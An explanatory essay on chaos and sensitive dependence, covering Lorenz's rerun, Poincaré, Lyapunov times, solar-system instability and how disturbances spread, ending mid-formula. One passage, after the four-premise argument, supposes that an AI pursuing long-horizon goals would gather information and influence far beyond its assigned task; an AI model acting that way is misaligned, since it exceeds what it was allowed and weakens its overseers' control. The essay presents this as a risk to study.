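# Sensitivity to initial conditions and how much of the present a distant outcome depends on

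## What it means for a distant outcome to depend on the present

Many physical systems depend sensitively on their initial conditions, which means that two copies that start out almost identical eventually have no more in common than two copies picked at random. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across this by accident around 1960, when he restarted a weather simulation from a rounded printout. He typed in 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127, and within two simulated months the new weather did not resemble the old at all.

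Lorenz had originally set out to test linear forecasting formulas on artificial weather. Some forecasters of the time predicted tomorrow's temperature as a weighted sum of recent readings from various places, and believed no other method could beat such formulas. He wrote twelve equations for a drastically simplified atmosphere and ran them on a desk-sized Royal McBee computer, which took about a minute to simulate a day. For a long time the simulated weather either settled down or repeated itself. Repeating weather was no use for the test, because a linear formula can predict it perfectly by copying the last cycle. The repetition stopped only when he made the heating vary with longitude as well as latitude.

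In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (2005) recalls that he wanted a closer look at one stretch of this weather, so he typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, ran the machine again and went for coffee. When he came back an hour later, the new output no longer matched the old, and he suspected a weak vacuum tube. The numbers had matched at first, then differed by one in the last decimal place, then by several, and the gap went on doubling about every four simulated days. The machine calculated with more decimals than the three it printed, so the values he typed in differed slightly from the originals. The arithmetic fits his account, since a gap of 0.000127 needs about twelve doublings, or 48 days, to become as large as 0.506 itself.

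(The famous digits come from the science writer Gleick, in *Chaos*. A 1990 profile in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine has 0.785329 and 0.785 instead, and Lorenz's book gives no digits at all. Gleick also dates the episode to the winter of 1961, which is hard to square with Lorenz's memory of having described the effect at a Tokyo meeting in 1960.)

The second run produced different weather but was just as representative of the model's behaviour as the original, as Motter and Campbell (2013) point out in *Chaos at Fifty*. Lorenz was excited by the implication for the real atmosphere. Nobody measures winds and temperatures to three decimal places everywhere, so if the atmosphere behaved like his twelve equations, long-range forecasting was impossible. He then looked for the simplest system with the same property, found one with three variables, and published it. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic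 Flow*, Lorenz (1963) reported that solutions which never repeat are ordinarily unstable to small modifications. Twelve years later the paper had fewer than 20 citations, by Motter and Campbell's count, but it is now the usual starting point for histories of chaos theory.

### State, trajectory and horizon

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that, together with its laws, determines its future. The state of an idealised pendulum consists of two numbers, the position and velocity of the bob. Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere needed twelve. With these numbers as coordinates, each state is a point in an abstract space, and the system's history is a curve through that space, called a *trajectory*. The *horizon*, which forecasters call the lead time, is the time between now and the outcome.

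Chaotic systems are deterministic, so only one future follows from any given state, and chance plays no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces much of the confusion on this point to treating "determined" and "predictable" as the same thing.

Sensitive dependence means more than that two neighbouring trajectories drift apart. Lorenz drew the line as follows. Suppose that a difference of one unit eventually grows to a hundred. If a difference of a hundredth of a unit then grows only to one, the system is not chaotic. If the hundredth also reaches a hundred units, and so does a millionth, given longer, then it is. In the usual formal version the gap between the trajectories grows exponentially while it is small,

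$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate. The practical consequence is that multiplying one's precision only adds to one's horizon. Lorenz's illustration was an old-fashioned pinball machine without flippers. The angle between the paths of two balls can easily grow tenfold each time they strike a pin, so a player needs ten times the control to hit one more pin along an intended path. An instrument that measured the ball's direction to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by two or three pins.

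In many systems, an outcome depends on less of the present the further ahead it lies. Gleick reports Lorenz telling an audience that the temperature of a cup of coffee might be hard to forecast one minute ahead but should be easy an hour ahead. After an hour the coffee is close to room temperature, no matter how its currents swirled at the start. Whether dependence widens or narrows with time therefore has to be checked for each system.

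### Poincaré's earlier statement

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré understood the essentials of sensitivity to initial conditions by 1890. He was studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and he found trajectories so tangled that he declined to draw them. Poincaré (1908) stated the idea most plainly in *Chance*, an essay for general readers, where he wrote that sometimes "small differences in the initial conditions produce very great ones in the final phenomena", and that prediction then becomes impossible. One of his examples was a cone balanced on its point, which a breath of air will topple to one side or the other. Another was the weather, where meteorologists can see that a cyclone will form somewhere, but a tenth of a degree at some point determines which districts it will devastate.

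Another of his examples fits the modern definition less well. If two minor planets differ in their daily motion by a thousandth of a second of arc, they will be a degree apart after ten thousand years and a full circle apart after three or four million. The small cause has a great effect, but the gap grows by the same amount every day, so halving the initial error doubles the time for which a forecast holds. If the gap grew exponentially, halving the error would extend the forecast by only one doubling time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "weak sensitive dependence" for a looser property that steady growth can satisfy.

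Physicists made little use of Poincaré's work for some seventy years. The standard explanations are that they had no computers and were occupied with relativity and quantum mechanics. Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, accepts both and adds a third, positivism, which rejected unobservable causes and treated laws of nature as summaries of observed regularities. Poincaré's colleagues Jacques Hadamard and Pierre Duhem understood the mathematics well but dismissed it as useless to physics because the differences that mattered were too small to observe. Stephen Smale, the topologist who revived the ideas in the 1960s, found them while browsing in another mathematician's collected works.

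Hadamard and Duhem were wrong about the physics, but their complaint still deserves an answer, because it is not obvious what it means for an outcome to depend on a difference that nobody can detect.

### Three senses of dependence

A distant outcome can "depend on" a present detail in at least three senses. The outcome has *counterfactual dependence* on the detail if it would have been different had the detail been different. The detail has *predictive relevance* if knowing it would improve a forecast of the outcome, given what else the forecaster knows. The detail gives an agent *leverage* if the agent could use it to move the outcome in a chosen direction.

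A gambling game from Poincaré's essay shows the difference between them. A player spins a needle on a dial with a hundred sections, alternately red and black. If the needle makes ten turns before it stops, it passes a thousand sections, and changing the player's push by one part in a thousand is enough to turn red into black. Now suppose (this part is not in Poincaré) that someone closes a door across the room, and the puff of air adds that thousandth to the push. The needle stops on black. Without the puff it would have stopped on red, so the colour counterfactually depends on the closing of the door.

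A gambler who hears the door and works out exactly what the puff does still can't bet any better. The gambler can judge the push to within perhaps one per cent, which leaves about ten possible sections, half of them red. If the puff shifts all ten along by one, half are still red. Poincaré gave the general reason. Whatever the probabilities of pushes of different strengths, they vary smoothly, so for a tiny ε a push between *a* and *a* + ε is almost exactly as likely as one between *a* + ε and *a* + 2ε. If successive intervals alternate between red and black, the two colours have equal total probabilities, and these stay equal when a puff adds ε to every push.

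Slamming the door on purpose would not help the gambler either, since it turns a win into a loss as often as a loss into a win. So the puff has neither predictive relevance nor leverage. Both would appear at once if the gambler had an instrument that measured the push to one part in ten thousand and could still slam the door in time. Counterfactual dependence is a fact about the needle and the air, whereas predictive relevance and leverage vary with what somebody knows and is able to do. (Predictive relevance can also occur alone. A falling barometer helps to forecast a storm, and nobody has ever stopped a storm by holding the pointer up.)

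Lorenz had more or less this disagreement with a friend, the meteorologist Robert White. On hearing about the rerun, White said that if small changes have large effects, people could control the weather by making the small changes that produce the weather they want. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had hoped for the same kind of control, with aircraft seeding clouds where calculations showed that a small push would have a large effect. According to Gleick, Lorenz replied that people could certainly change the weather, but they would never know what it would otherwise have done. He compared this to shuffling a well-shuffled pack of cards once more, which changes the player's luck, though no one can say whether for better or worse.

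Lorenz took up the same idea in a 1972 talk, in which he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People have since used "butterfly effect" as a name for sensitive dependence in general. Lorenz left the question open. He observed that a flap that could cause a tornado could equally well prevent one, and he proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often. No one could settle the question by experiment, because there is only one atmosphere and nobody can run it twice. His evidence came mostly from pairs of computer simulations with slightly different starting points, much like his two runs on the Royal McBee.

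### Three ways in which dependence can widen

When a later outcome depends counterfactually on more of the present, it can depend on finer details, more distant places, or more kinds of variable.

In the pinball machine, predicting the ball's path past each further pin requires another decimal place in its starting direction. Distance matters more in the weather. Whether it rains on a street in the next ten minutes depends mostly on the clouds nearby, while next month's storm may depend on the air over another continent. In 1972, Lorenz considered it an open question how far such influences reach. He thought it entirely possible for a disturbance to travel thousands of miles within the temperate latitudes of one hemisphere without crossing the equator, because the tropical atmosphere behaves almost like a different fluid.

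Looking further back in time can add new kinds of variable to those an outcome depends on. In an example from Poincaré, a man is walking to his business when a slater working on a roof drops a tile and kills him. Half a second beforehand, the outcome depends on the positions and speeds of the man and the tile. An hour beforehand, it also depends on the man's appointments and the contractor's plans for the roof, and nobody studying one would have thought to look at the other. Poincaré wrote that people cannot take in the whole universe, so they cut it into slices, and that two of these slices interact from time to time.

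The dependence can widen in one of these ways without widening in the others. A pinball player may need more and more decimal places to predict the ball's path, but the machine stays the same size and has the same variables. A ripple on a pond spreads farther from the stone every second but gets fainter.

### The argument from long horizons to wide footprints

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument about agents, that is, about anything that observes the world and acts to bring outcomes about. Call the part of the world that an agent has reason to observe or change, in order to bring a goal about, the *causal footprint* of that goal. The argument has four premises:

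1. Small differences in the present state grow with time.
2. With a longer horizon, the differences that alter a given outcome can come from more of the present state.
3. Economic and social outcomes behave like this too.
4. An agent that pursues an outcome has reason to observe or control what the outcome depends on.

On this argument, achieving a longer-range goal depends on more of the present. A baker who wants to sell today's bread has reason to watch foot traffic and perhaps the weather, while one who wants to own the country's largest bakery chain in thirty years would have reason to follow wheat breeding, interest rates, elections and much else.

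The weather is the best test of the premises that differences grow and that they come from ever more of the present, because forecasters have spent decades measuring how far ahead they can predict it. The traditional answer is about two weeks. The premise about economies and societies rests on far fewer measurements. Poincaré thought history offered the best example, since deflecting one sperm cell by a hundredth of an inch would have prevented Napoleon's birth and changed a continent's fate. But in the same essay he held that human affairs preserve some things that shuffling destroys in a deck of cards, such as people's habit of following one another like sheep, and he therefore denied that the laws of chance apply to juries and parliaments.

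The premise about reasons links a fact about the world to what an agent should do about it, whereas the claims about growing differences concern counterfactual dependence. An agent ordinarily has reason to observe something because it is predictively relevant, and reason to control it because it offers leverage. The argument therefore also requires that counterfactual dependence, predictive relevance and leverage occur together at least some of the time.

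The argument matters for AI because a system that ran a company or a research programme for years would be pursuing distant outcomes. If those outcomes depended on much of the present, the system would have reason to gather information and influence far outside its assigned task. If the argument is sound, people who set goals for such systems would have to treat a long horizon as a risk in itself, even when the goal is harmless.

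## How fast small differences grow: Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov times

The argument from long horizons rests on the premise that small differences grow, and how much follows from that premise depends on how fast they grow. In a gas, an immeasurably small difference can grow a millionfold in less than a nanosecond. Among the planets, the same growth takes tens of millions of years, so the planets are predictable for every human purpose. Physicists compare such systems by their growth rate λ, called the *largest Lyapunov exponent* after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

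### From a growth rate to a prediction time

With *d*(*t*) again standing for the gap between two states at time *t*, the exact definition is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{d(0)\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{d(t)}{d(0)}.$$

Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, stress that the order of the two limits matters. A chaotic system stays within a bounded range of states, so a gap of fixed starting size eventually stops growing, and its average growth rate over infinite time is zero. Taking the starting gap to zero first lets the growth continue for as long as the averaging does.

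The exponent is called the "largest" because a system has as many exponents as there are numbers describing its state. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues describe a tiny ball of possible starting states around the true one. Over time the ball deforms into an ellipsoid, and each axis stretches or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, given by one of the exponents. Almost any error has some component along the fastest-growing axis, and that component soon outweighs the others.

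The prediction time follows in two lines. Suppose that a forecaster starts with an error δ and can tolerate an error Δ. The forecast is good until the time *T* at which δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72. Doubling takes 0.69 Lyapunov times and tenfold growth takes 2.3.

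For example, suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, that the forecaster can tolerate an error of five degrees, and that the initial error is half a degree. The error reaches that limit, a tenfold increase, in 3.3 days. Thermometers a thousand times better would extend the forecast to 13.3 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would extend it to 23.3. Each improvement adds about ten days because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error of around 10⁻¹⁰⁹ degrees. Tolerating twice the error would add only one day. If errors doubled every two days, the same measurements would give forecasts twice as long, but the doubling time depends on λ, a property of the system that no instrument can change.

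### The doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. Double the number, then drop the whole-number part if there is one:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary notation the chaos is easy to see. The digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Here are two starting values that differ only in their seventh digit:

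| Step | First value | Second value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101101001… | 0.101101101… | 1/128 |
| 1 | 0.01101001… | 0.01101101… | 1/64 |
| 2 | 0.1101001… | 0.1101101… | 1/32 |
| 3 | 0.101001… | 0.101101… | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0.01001… | 0.01101… | 1/8 |
| 5 | 0.1001… | 0.1101… | 1/4 |
| 6 | 0.001… | 0.101… | 1/2 |

The leading digit is 0 if a number lies in the lower half of the range and 1 if it lies in the upper half. The two sequences are in the same half through step 5 and in opposite halves at step 6. The gap doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

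At each step, the next digit of the starting value determines which half of the range the number is in. At step 99 this is the hundredth digit, and the earlier digits no longer matter. Changing the first digit shifts the starting value by half the range but leaves every value from step 1 onwards the same, while changing the hundredth shifts it by less than 10⁻³⁰ and flips the outcome at step 99. In this system, a longer horizon therefore changes which digit the outcome counterfactually depends on, but doesn't make it depend on more digits. An observer measuring the starting value, however, has to get the first ninety-nine digits before the hundredth, because measurements yield coarse digits before fine ones.

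### Bits of initial detail

The doubling map uses up one bit (binary digit) of initial detail per step. The *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy* extends this count to other systems. Its definition starts by dividing the possible states into small cells and recording which cell the system occupies at each moment. States that start in the same cell soon take different routes through the others, and the number of routes with appreciable probability grows like e^(ht) over time *t*. The entropy is the rate *h* in the limit of ever smaller cells, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits per unit time.

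Boffetta and colleagues explain the link between information and the Lyapunov exponent λ with an example in which someone on Earth wants to send a friend on Mars the whole course of a chaotic system with a single variable, accurate to within Δ. The sender transmits the rule and a starting value accurate to δ, and the friend computes the rest. The friend's error reaches Δ after an average time of (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). The sender then has to transmit a correction of log₂(Δ/δ) bits to bring the error back down to δ. The average transmission rate is therefore λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. This rate doesn't depend on δ, because a smaller δ increases the bits per correction and the time between corrections in the same proportion.

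Tracking a system with several variables requires corrections in every direction where small differences grow. Pesin's formula accordingly equates the entropy with the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, though in general the sum is only an upper bound. The minimum data rate for controlling an unstable system is a closely related quantity.

For almost every starting value of the doubling map, no computer program much shorter than the string of binary digits can generate it, and nobody could tell the digits from a record of coin tosses. Because the digits can't be compressed much, a forecaster who wants to predict a hundred steps has to obtain about a hundred bits.

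### Gases, weather and planets

The molecules of a gas behave roughly like colliding balls. A slight change in where two balls touch changes the angle at which they rebound, which leads to a larger displacement by the next collision. In *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, van Zon calculated the exponent for a dilute gas using a simplified model in which every particle carries a clock that advances at collisions, and simulations of hard spheres agreed with the result. For argon at room temperature, the Lyapunov time is about 37 trillionths of a second.

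In Lorenz's twelve-equation weather, the gap between the two runs doubled about every four days, which makes the Lyapunov time just under six days. The real atmosphere has no single rate, since errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles instead of spinning steadily, has a Lyapunov time of 36 days. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the orbits of the inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars).

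To compare these systems, suppose each forecast starts with an error one millionth of the largest acceptable error. The error reaches that limit after about 14 Lyapunov times, which is half a nanosecond for the argon, 80 days for Lorenz's model and nearly 70 million years for the inner planets.

### Chaos in the solar system

Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another would eventually disorder their orbits. In the 1770s Laplace and Lagrange showed that, to a first approximation, the sizes of the orbits stay constant and their shapes only oscillate. Poincaré later proved that the series astronomers used for such calculations generally do not converge, so astronomers could not use them to prove that the orbits are stable for all time, and further progress required computers.

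Mercury moves so quickly that a direct calculation of the planets' orbits has to advance in steps of about half a day. In the 1980s, the only one available for a realistic model of all the planets covered 44 centuries. Laskar instead wrote equations for the slow deformation of the orbits, averaging out the planets' motion along them. The equations had more than 150,000 terms, but the computer could take steps of 500 years and cover 200 million years in a few hours. Laskar reported in 1989 that the inner planets are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the figure in 1992 with a direct calculation over 100 million years.

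In Laskar's illustration, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. These figures are rounded. With a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 million years, the error would be only about 7 million kilometres after 100 million years, but it would reach 150 million kilometres only 15 million years later. Measuring the Earth's position to 15 millimetres instead of 15 metres would extend the forecast by about 35 million years.

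Past 100 million years or so, a computed trajectory is only one of many possible futures. Laskar used this in 1994 to find out whether Mercury could collide with Venus. For that, the *eccentricity* of Mercury's orbit, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse, would have to rise from about 0.2 to more than 0.7. Laskar ran the averaged equations for 500 million years, then ran four more versions of the next stretch with a planet displaced by 15 metres, kept the version in which Mercury's orbit became most eccentric, and repeated the procedure from there. After 13 rounds and less than 3.5 billion simulated years, the eccentricity exceeded 0.9. Laskar could steer the simulated Mercury with 15-metre displacements only because he had computed every version before choosing one. The same procedure did not produce collisions for Venus, Earth and Mars.

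*Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (Laskar and Gastineau, 2009) estimates how likely such a future is when no one chooses the branches. Laskar and Gastineau ran 2,501 direct simulations of the next 5 billion years from slightly different starting points, all compatible with what astronomers know. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, and in many of these Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun. In one run, Mars's orbit stretched too, and the inner solar system fell apart after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau reran that episode 201 times with small variations. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of the reruns, Venus hit it in 18, and Mercury hit it in one.

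An earlier set of 1,000 runs with the averaged equations had also given about 1%, and *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (Batygin, Fuller and Adams, 2026) calls the figure statistically settled. So nobody can predict where Mercury will be in a billion years, but the probability of disaster is fairly well known, and measuring today's positions more precisely would hardly change it.

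The probability of a collision is much more sensitive to the equations. Each planet's elliptical orbit slowly turns, Mercury's by 5.58 seconds of arc a year and Jupiter's by 4.25. If the two rates matched, Jupiter's pulls would add up and stretch Mercury's orbit. General relativity adds 0.43 seconds to Mercury's rate, moving it further from Jupiter's. When Laskar left relativity out, the chance of collisions within 5 billion years rose from 1% to 60%. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022), which used between 1,000 and 100,000 simulations at a time, likewise found that terms astronomers usually regard as unimportant strongly affect the odds.

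### Passing stars

All of these runs treat the solar system as isolated, but about 20 stars pass within about three light years of the Sun every million years. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, simulated 1,000 futures of 5 billion years, each with a different random sequence of passing stars. The solar system lost at least one planet in five of these futures, compared with one of 1,000 control runs in which the stars had a thousandth of their mass. In one of the five, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass passed within 55 Earth-Sun distances of the Sun, and every inner planet eventually left the solar system or collided with another planet.

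Five against one is too small a sample to support a conclusion, so Kaib and Raymond simulated 2,000 more futures, each with one encounter so strong that the Sun has only a 5% chance of having one like it in 5 billion years. The solar system lost a planet in 225 of them, or 11.3%. Multiplying by 5% gives a 0.56% chance that a passing star will destabilise the planets. The usual estimate for instability from internal causes is 0.8–1%, so on their figures passing stars increase the total risk by 50–80%. They estimate a chance of about 0.2% that the Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system, and about 4% that the solar system will lose Pluto, which earlier studies had considered completely stable.

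The comparison is between Kaib and Raymond's 0.56% and an internal risk that other people calculated. Their control runs produced one unstable system instead of the expected eight to ten. They suspect bad luck, along with a choice of coordinates in their software that may make Mercury look too stable. As a check, they repeated a set of strong encounters, using different software to simulate the aftermath, and got similar rates.

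Whether a passing star destabilizes the planets depends heavily on how it changes the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. Neptune now takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. About 4% of the simulated systems became unstable when an encounter lowered this ratio to 1.92, but 58% did when it raised the ratio by the same amount, to 2.00, where the two planets' pulls on each other repeat in time with their orbits. The median delay between the star's passage and the loss of the first planet was 1.7 billion years.

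Mercury's future over a few million years depends on little outside the solar system, but over billions of years it also depends on stars that are now far from the Sun. Researchers disagree about how soon such stars start to matter. Kaib and Raymond argued in 2024 that passing stars interfere with reconstructions of the Earth's past orbit, which geologists use to date ancient climates. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) found no such effect over the past 56 million years, and attributed the earlier result to a simplified model that left out the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. The Moon's influence stabilises the orbits. Whether fuller models would also change the results for billions of years is an open question, because running them for that long takes a lot of computation.

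### What the exponent leaves out

Boffetta and colleagues call the prediction-time formula too naive for any realistic system. It assumes that errors grow at a constant rate, but the rate varies along the trajectory, so a forecast made when errors are growing slowly lasts longer than average. Even averaging over billions of years may not remove this variation. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) reports that over 5 billion years the Lyapunov time of the inner planets is most often around 4 million years, seldom below 2 million, and above 10 million in 1% of simulated futures. The spread does not shrink as the simulations get longer.

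The exponent also describes only errors too small to alter their own growth rate, and real errors may be larger. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* uses a *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, which is the logarithm of a fixed factor, say 2, divided by the average time an error of a given size takes to grow by that factor. For very small errors this equals the ordinary exponent, but for larger ones it can be quite different, as it is in the atmosphere.

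A system with a short Lyapunov time can also remain stable for a very long time. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) estimates the probability of an instability among the inner planets at about 0.5% after 5 billion years, 20% after 20 billion and 50% after 40 billion. Forty billion years is about 8,000 times their Lyapunov time. The Lyapunov exponent alone does not determine these probabilities. An earlier study, *Chaos in the Solar System*, roughly estimated Mercury's lifetime at 10 trillion years, about 250 times too long.

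The reason is that the error grows mostly in directions that don't threaten the system's stability. Similarly, if the speeds of runners on a circular track are slightly uncertain, after enough laps we can't say where on the track each runner is, but they are all still on it. Mogavero and colleagues explain that the fast growth mainly affects the angles that describe how the planets' orbits are oriented and contributes little to changes in the orbits' shape. They calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of a simplified model of the inner planets, and the corresponding times ranged from a few million years to about 500 million. The longest times belong to combinations of the orbits' properties that stay nearly constant, and these combinations appear to hold the system together.

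The giant planets are a more extreme case, with a Lyapunov time of about 10 million years, according to *The Great Inequality and the Dynamical Disintegration of the Outer Solar System* (2020), but orbits that would last for around 10¹⁸ years if nothing disturbed them. The death of the Sun, which will shed nearly half its mass, may disrupt them much sooner. If the gas left smoothly, the orbits would just expand, but white dwarfs, the remnants of such stars, seem to receive a kick at birth, which suggests that the gas leaves in lopsided lumps. Batygin and colleagues simulated about 4,600 lumps, each changing the Sun's velocity by about 7 metres per second in a random direction. In about 90% of these runs, the outer planets' orbits became unstable within 3 billion years of the white dwarf's formation. The combined push grows with the square root of the number of lumps, as in a random walk,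 so this large effect of small causes doesn't rely on exponential growth.

Small differences can also grow exponentially without chaos. Without the step that drops the whole-number part, the doubling map becomes plain doubling, as in a culture of bacteria that divide every hour. Two cultures that start with 1,000 and 1,001 cells differ by more than a million cells after twenty hours. The gap grows at the same rate as in the doubling map, ln 2 per step. But the larger culture is still 0.1% larger, so anyone who knew the initial number to within 0.1% can forecast the final number to the same precision.

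In a chaotic system, the states stay within a bounded range, so the gap between two nearby states grows until it is about as large as the range, and the forecast is then no better than a guess. Bacteria with unlimited food and two savings accounts that earn the same interest can grow without such a limit. A widening gap in cells, people or pounds is evidence of chaos only if it also widens as a share of the total.

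## How the region that matters grows with the horizon

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a difference grows, but not where it spreads. The doubling map has only one variable, so a difference has no other variables to spread to. In the atmosphere, a difference over one town has to travel before it can change the weather over another. How much of the present can alter a later outcome therefore depends on how fast differences travel as well as how fast they grow.

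### How a disturbance spreads

Simulated chains of magnets show both rates clearly. In *Light-cone spreading of perturbations and the butterfly effect*, Das, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2018) simulated rings of up to 2,048 small magnets, called spins. Each spin is an arrow that swivels in response to its two neighbours, without any randomness. They started two copies of a ring, differing only by a tiny rotation of one spin, and repeated the comparison for thousands of random starting states. The copies diverged at that spin, then at its neighbours, then further out. Each edge of the disturbed stretch moved outwards at a steady 1.64 spins per unit of time. On a graph of position against time, the disturbed stretch is a wedge that widens from a point. Physicists call it a cone, after the light cone of relativity, which contains everything that a flash of light can reach.

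The growth rate now depends on where one looks. Suppose an observer sets off from the rotated spin at speed *v* and compares the two copies at each spin along the way. The gap that this observer finds changes roughly as

$$d(vt,\,t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda(v)\,t},$$

where λ(*v*) is the *velocity-dependent Lyapunov exponent*. For an observer who stays put it is the ordinary exponent λ, which is 0.49 in this chain. A moving observer finds slower growth, because the disturbance has had less time to build up in the places that the observer is just reaching. The simulations fit the formula

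$$\lambda(v) = \lambda\left[1 - (v/v_B)^2\right]$$

very well, with *v*_B equal to 1.64. At half that speed the exponent is 0.37, and at 1.64 it is zero. An observer who moves faster still outruns the disturbance and finds a gap that shrinks.

In *Velocity-dependent Lyapunov exponents in many-body quantum, semi-classical, and classical chaos* (2018), Khemani, Huse and Nahum use this zero to define the spreading speed in general, and note that it can differ by direction. They picture a disturbance as travelling along paths from neighbour to neighbour, with each step multiplying it by some factor. The effect at a distant place is the sum over all the paths that arrive in time. Far more paths end near the start than far away, because only fairly direct paths get far. If we follow the effect outward faster than the spreading speed, so few paths arrive that their sum shrinks with time.

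Khemani and colleagues point out that disturbances also spread in a cone, at a fixed speed, in many non-chaotic systems. In those systems λ(*v*) is never positive, so disturbances do not grow exponentially inside the cone. The spreading speed determines how far away a detail can be and still affect the outcome, and the exponent determines how small it can be.

### The region of dependence

The same cone can be read backwards from an outcome, such as the direction of one spin at a time *t* from now. A slight rotation of some other spin today can grow and affect that outcome only if that spin is less than *vt* away, where *v* is now the spreading speed. The *region of dependence* is therefore 2*vt* across, or 328 spins for a horizon of 100 time units. In *d* dimensions its size is about (2*vt*)^*d*, so doubling the horizon doubles the region along a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies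 it by eight in a volume. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth of the differences themselves.

The size of the initial change hardly affects how far its effects spread. By the formula above, in a long enough chain, a rotation of one hundred-millionth completely alters spins up to about 1,610 places away within 1,000 time units. A rotation a million times smaller completely alters spins up to about 1,585 places away in the same time.

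A spin's direction helps predict other spins only over a much shorter distance. Das and colleagues also measured the ordinary correlation between one spin now and another spin later, which is roughly what an observer could use to guess the later spin from the first alone. This correlation spreads by diffusion, over a distance proportional to the square root of time, and weakens as it spreads. When the horizon is four times as long, the region of counterfactual dependence is four times as wide, but the region where a single spin helps with prediction is only twice as wide.

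In some systems, the cone widens only for a while. In *Spatio-temporal spread of perturbations in a driven dissipative Duffing chain*, Chatterjee, Kundu and Kulkarni (2020) simulated 1,025 linked oscillators, each subject to friction and a regular push, and shifted the middle one by a millionth. With some settings, the difference spread in a steady cone throughout the simulation. With others, it spread and grew for a while, then died away everywhere, tracing a balloon shape on the map of the disturbance. In that case, as with Lorenz's cup of coffee, the outcome eventually depends on less of the present as the horizon lengthens. Stronger pushing favoured lasting chaos, and stronger friction suppressed it.

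The constant speed also depends on each part acting mainly on its neighbours. Das and colleagues suspect that the speed may not be constant where spins act directly on distant spins. The same may be true of supply networks, where firms buy from suppliers on other continents.

### Influence in the atmosphere

Air acts mainly on neighbouring air, but the atmosphere is far from uniform. In the middle latitudes, the wind several kilometres up blows mostly from west to east, meandering north and south. These meanders, called Rossby waves, usually come in small groups known as wave packets.

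*Rossby Wave Packets on the Midlatitude Waveguide* (Wirth, Riemer and colleagues, 2018) describes a wave packet, a group of bends in the wind, that crossed North America in August 2002. Over 48 hours the bends moved about 10° of longitude east, but the packet moved about 40°, because new bends formed at the front while the rearmost one faded. The packet was a forerunner of the storm that made the river Elbe flood that month, and forecasts handled that storm badly even a few days ahead. A change over the Pacific can thus affect a storm over Europe well before any Pacific weather system could get there.

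Forecast errors spread in much the same way. According to Wirth and colleagues, both errors and the effects of extra observations move east faster than the individual bends do. When a tropical cyclone drifts into the middle latitudes and meets the jet stream, forecast uncertainty spreads in a cone whose edges move at roughly the speeds of the bends and the packet. At the speeds of the August 2002 packet, that cone would cover the stretch from 20° to 80° east of its starting point after four days. The weather at a given place in four days' time would therefore depend on current conditions 20° to 80° to the west. As the horizon grows, this region widens and moves farther upstream.

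### Tracing a forecast back to its sources

A forecast has millions of initial values, too many for meteorologists to change each one in turn and rerun the forecast to find out which ones a particular outcome depends on. Each rerun would show how one change affects every part of the forecast. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) explains how an *adjoint model* instead works backwards from one part of the forecast to show how every possible small change in the initial values would affect it.

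As a toy example, suppose that towns lie in a row from west to east. Tomorrow's departure from normal temperature in each town is 0.5 times today's departure there plus 0.6 times today's departure in the next town to the west. The table shows how much an extra degree today in each town changes the forecast for one town.

| Days ahead | The town itself | One town west | Two towns west | Three towns west |
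|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.216 |

Each entry is 0.5 times the entry above it plus 0.6 times the entry above and to the left, so each extra day takes a single pass, however many towns there are. The three-day forecast depends on four towns, most strongly on the one two places upstream.

A real adjoint model does this for winds, temperatures and humidity at every point of a grid. If *J* is the quantity of interest, such as the pressure at the centre of a storm, and the matrix *M*ₖ describes what step *k* of the forecast does to small differences, then

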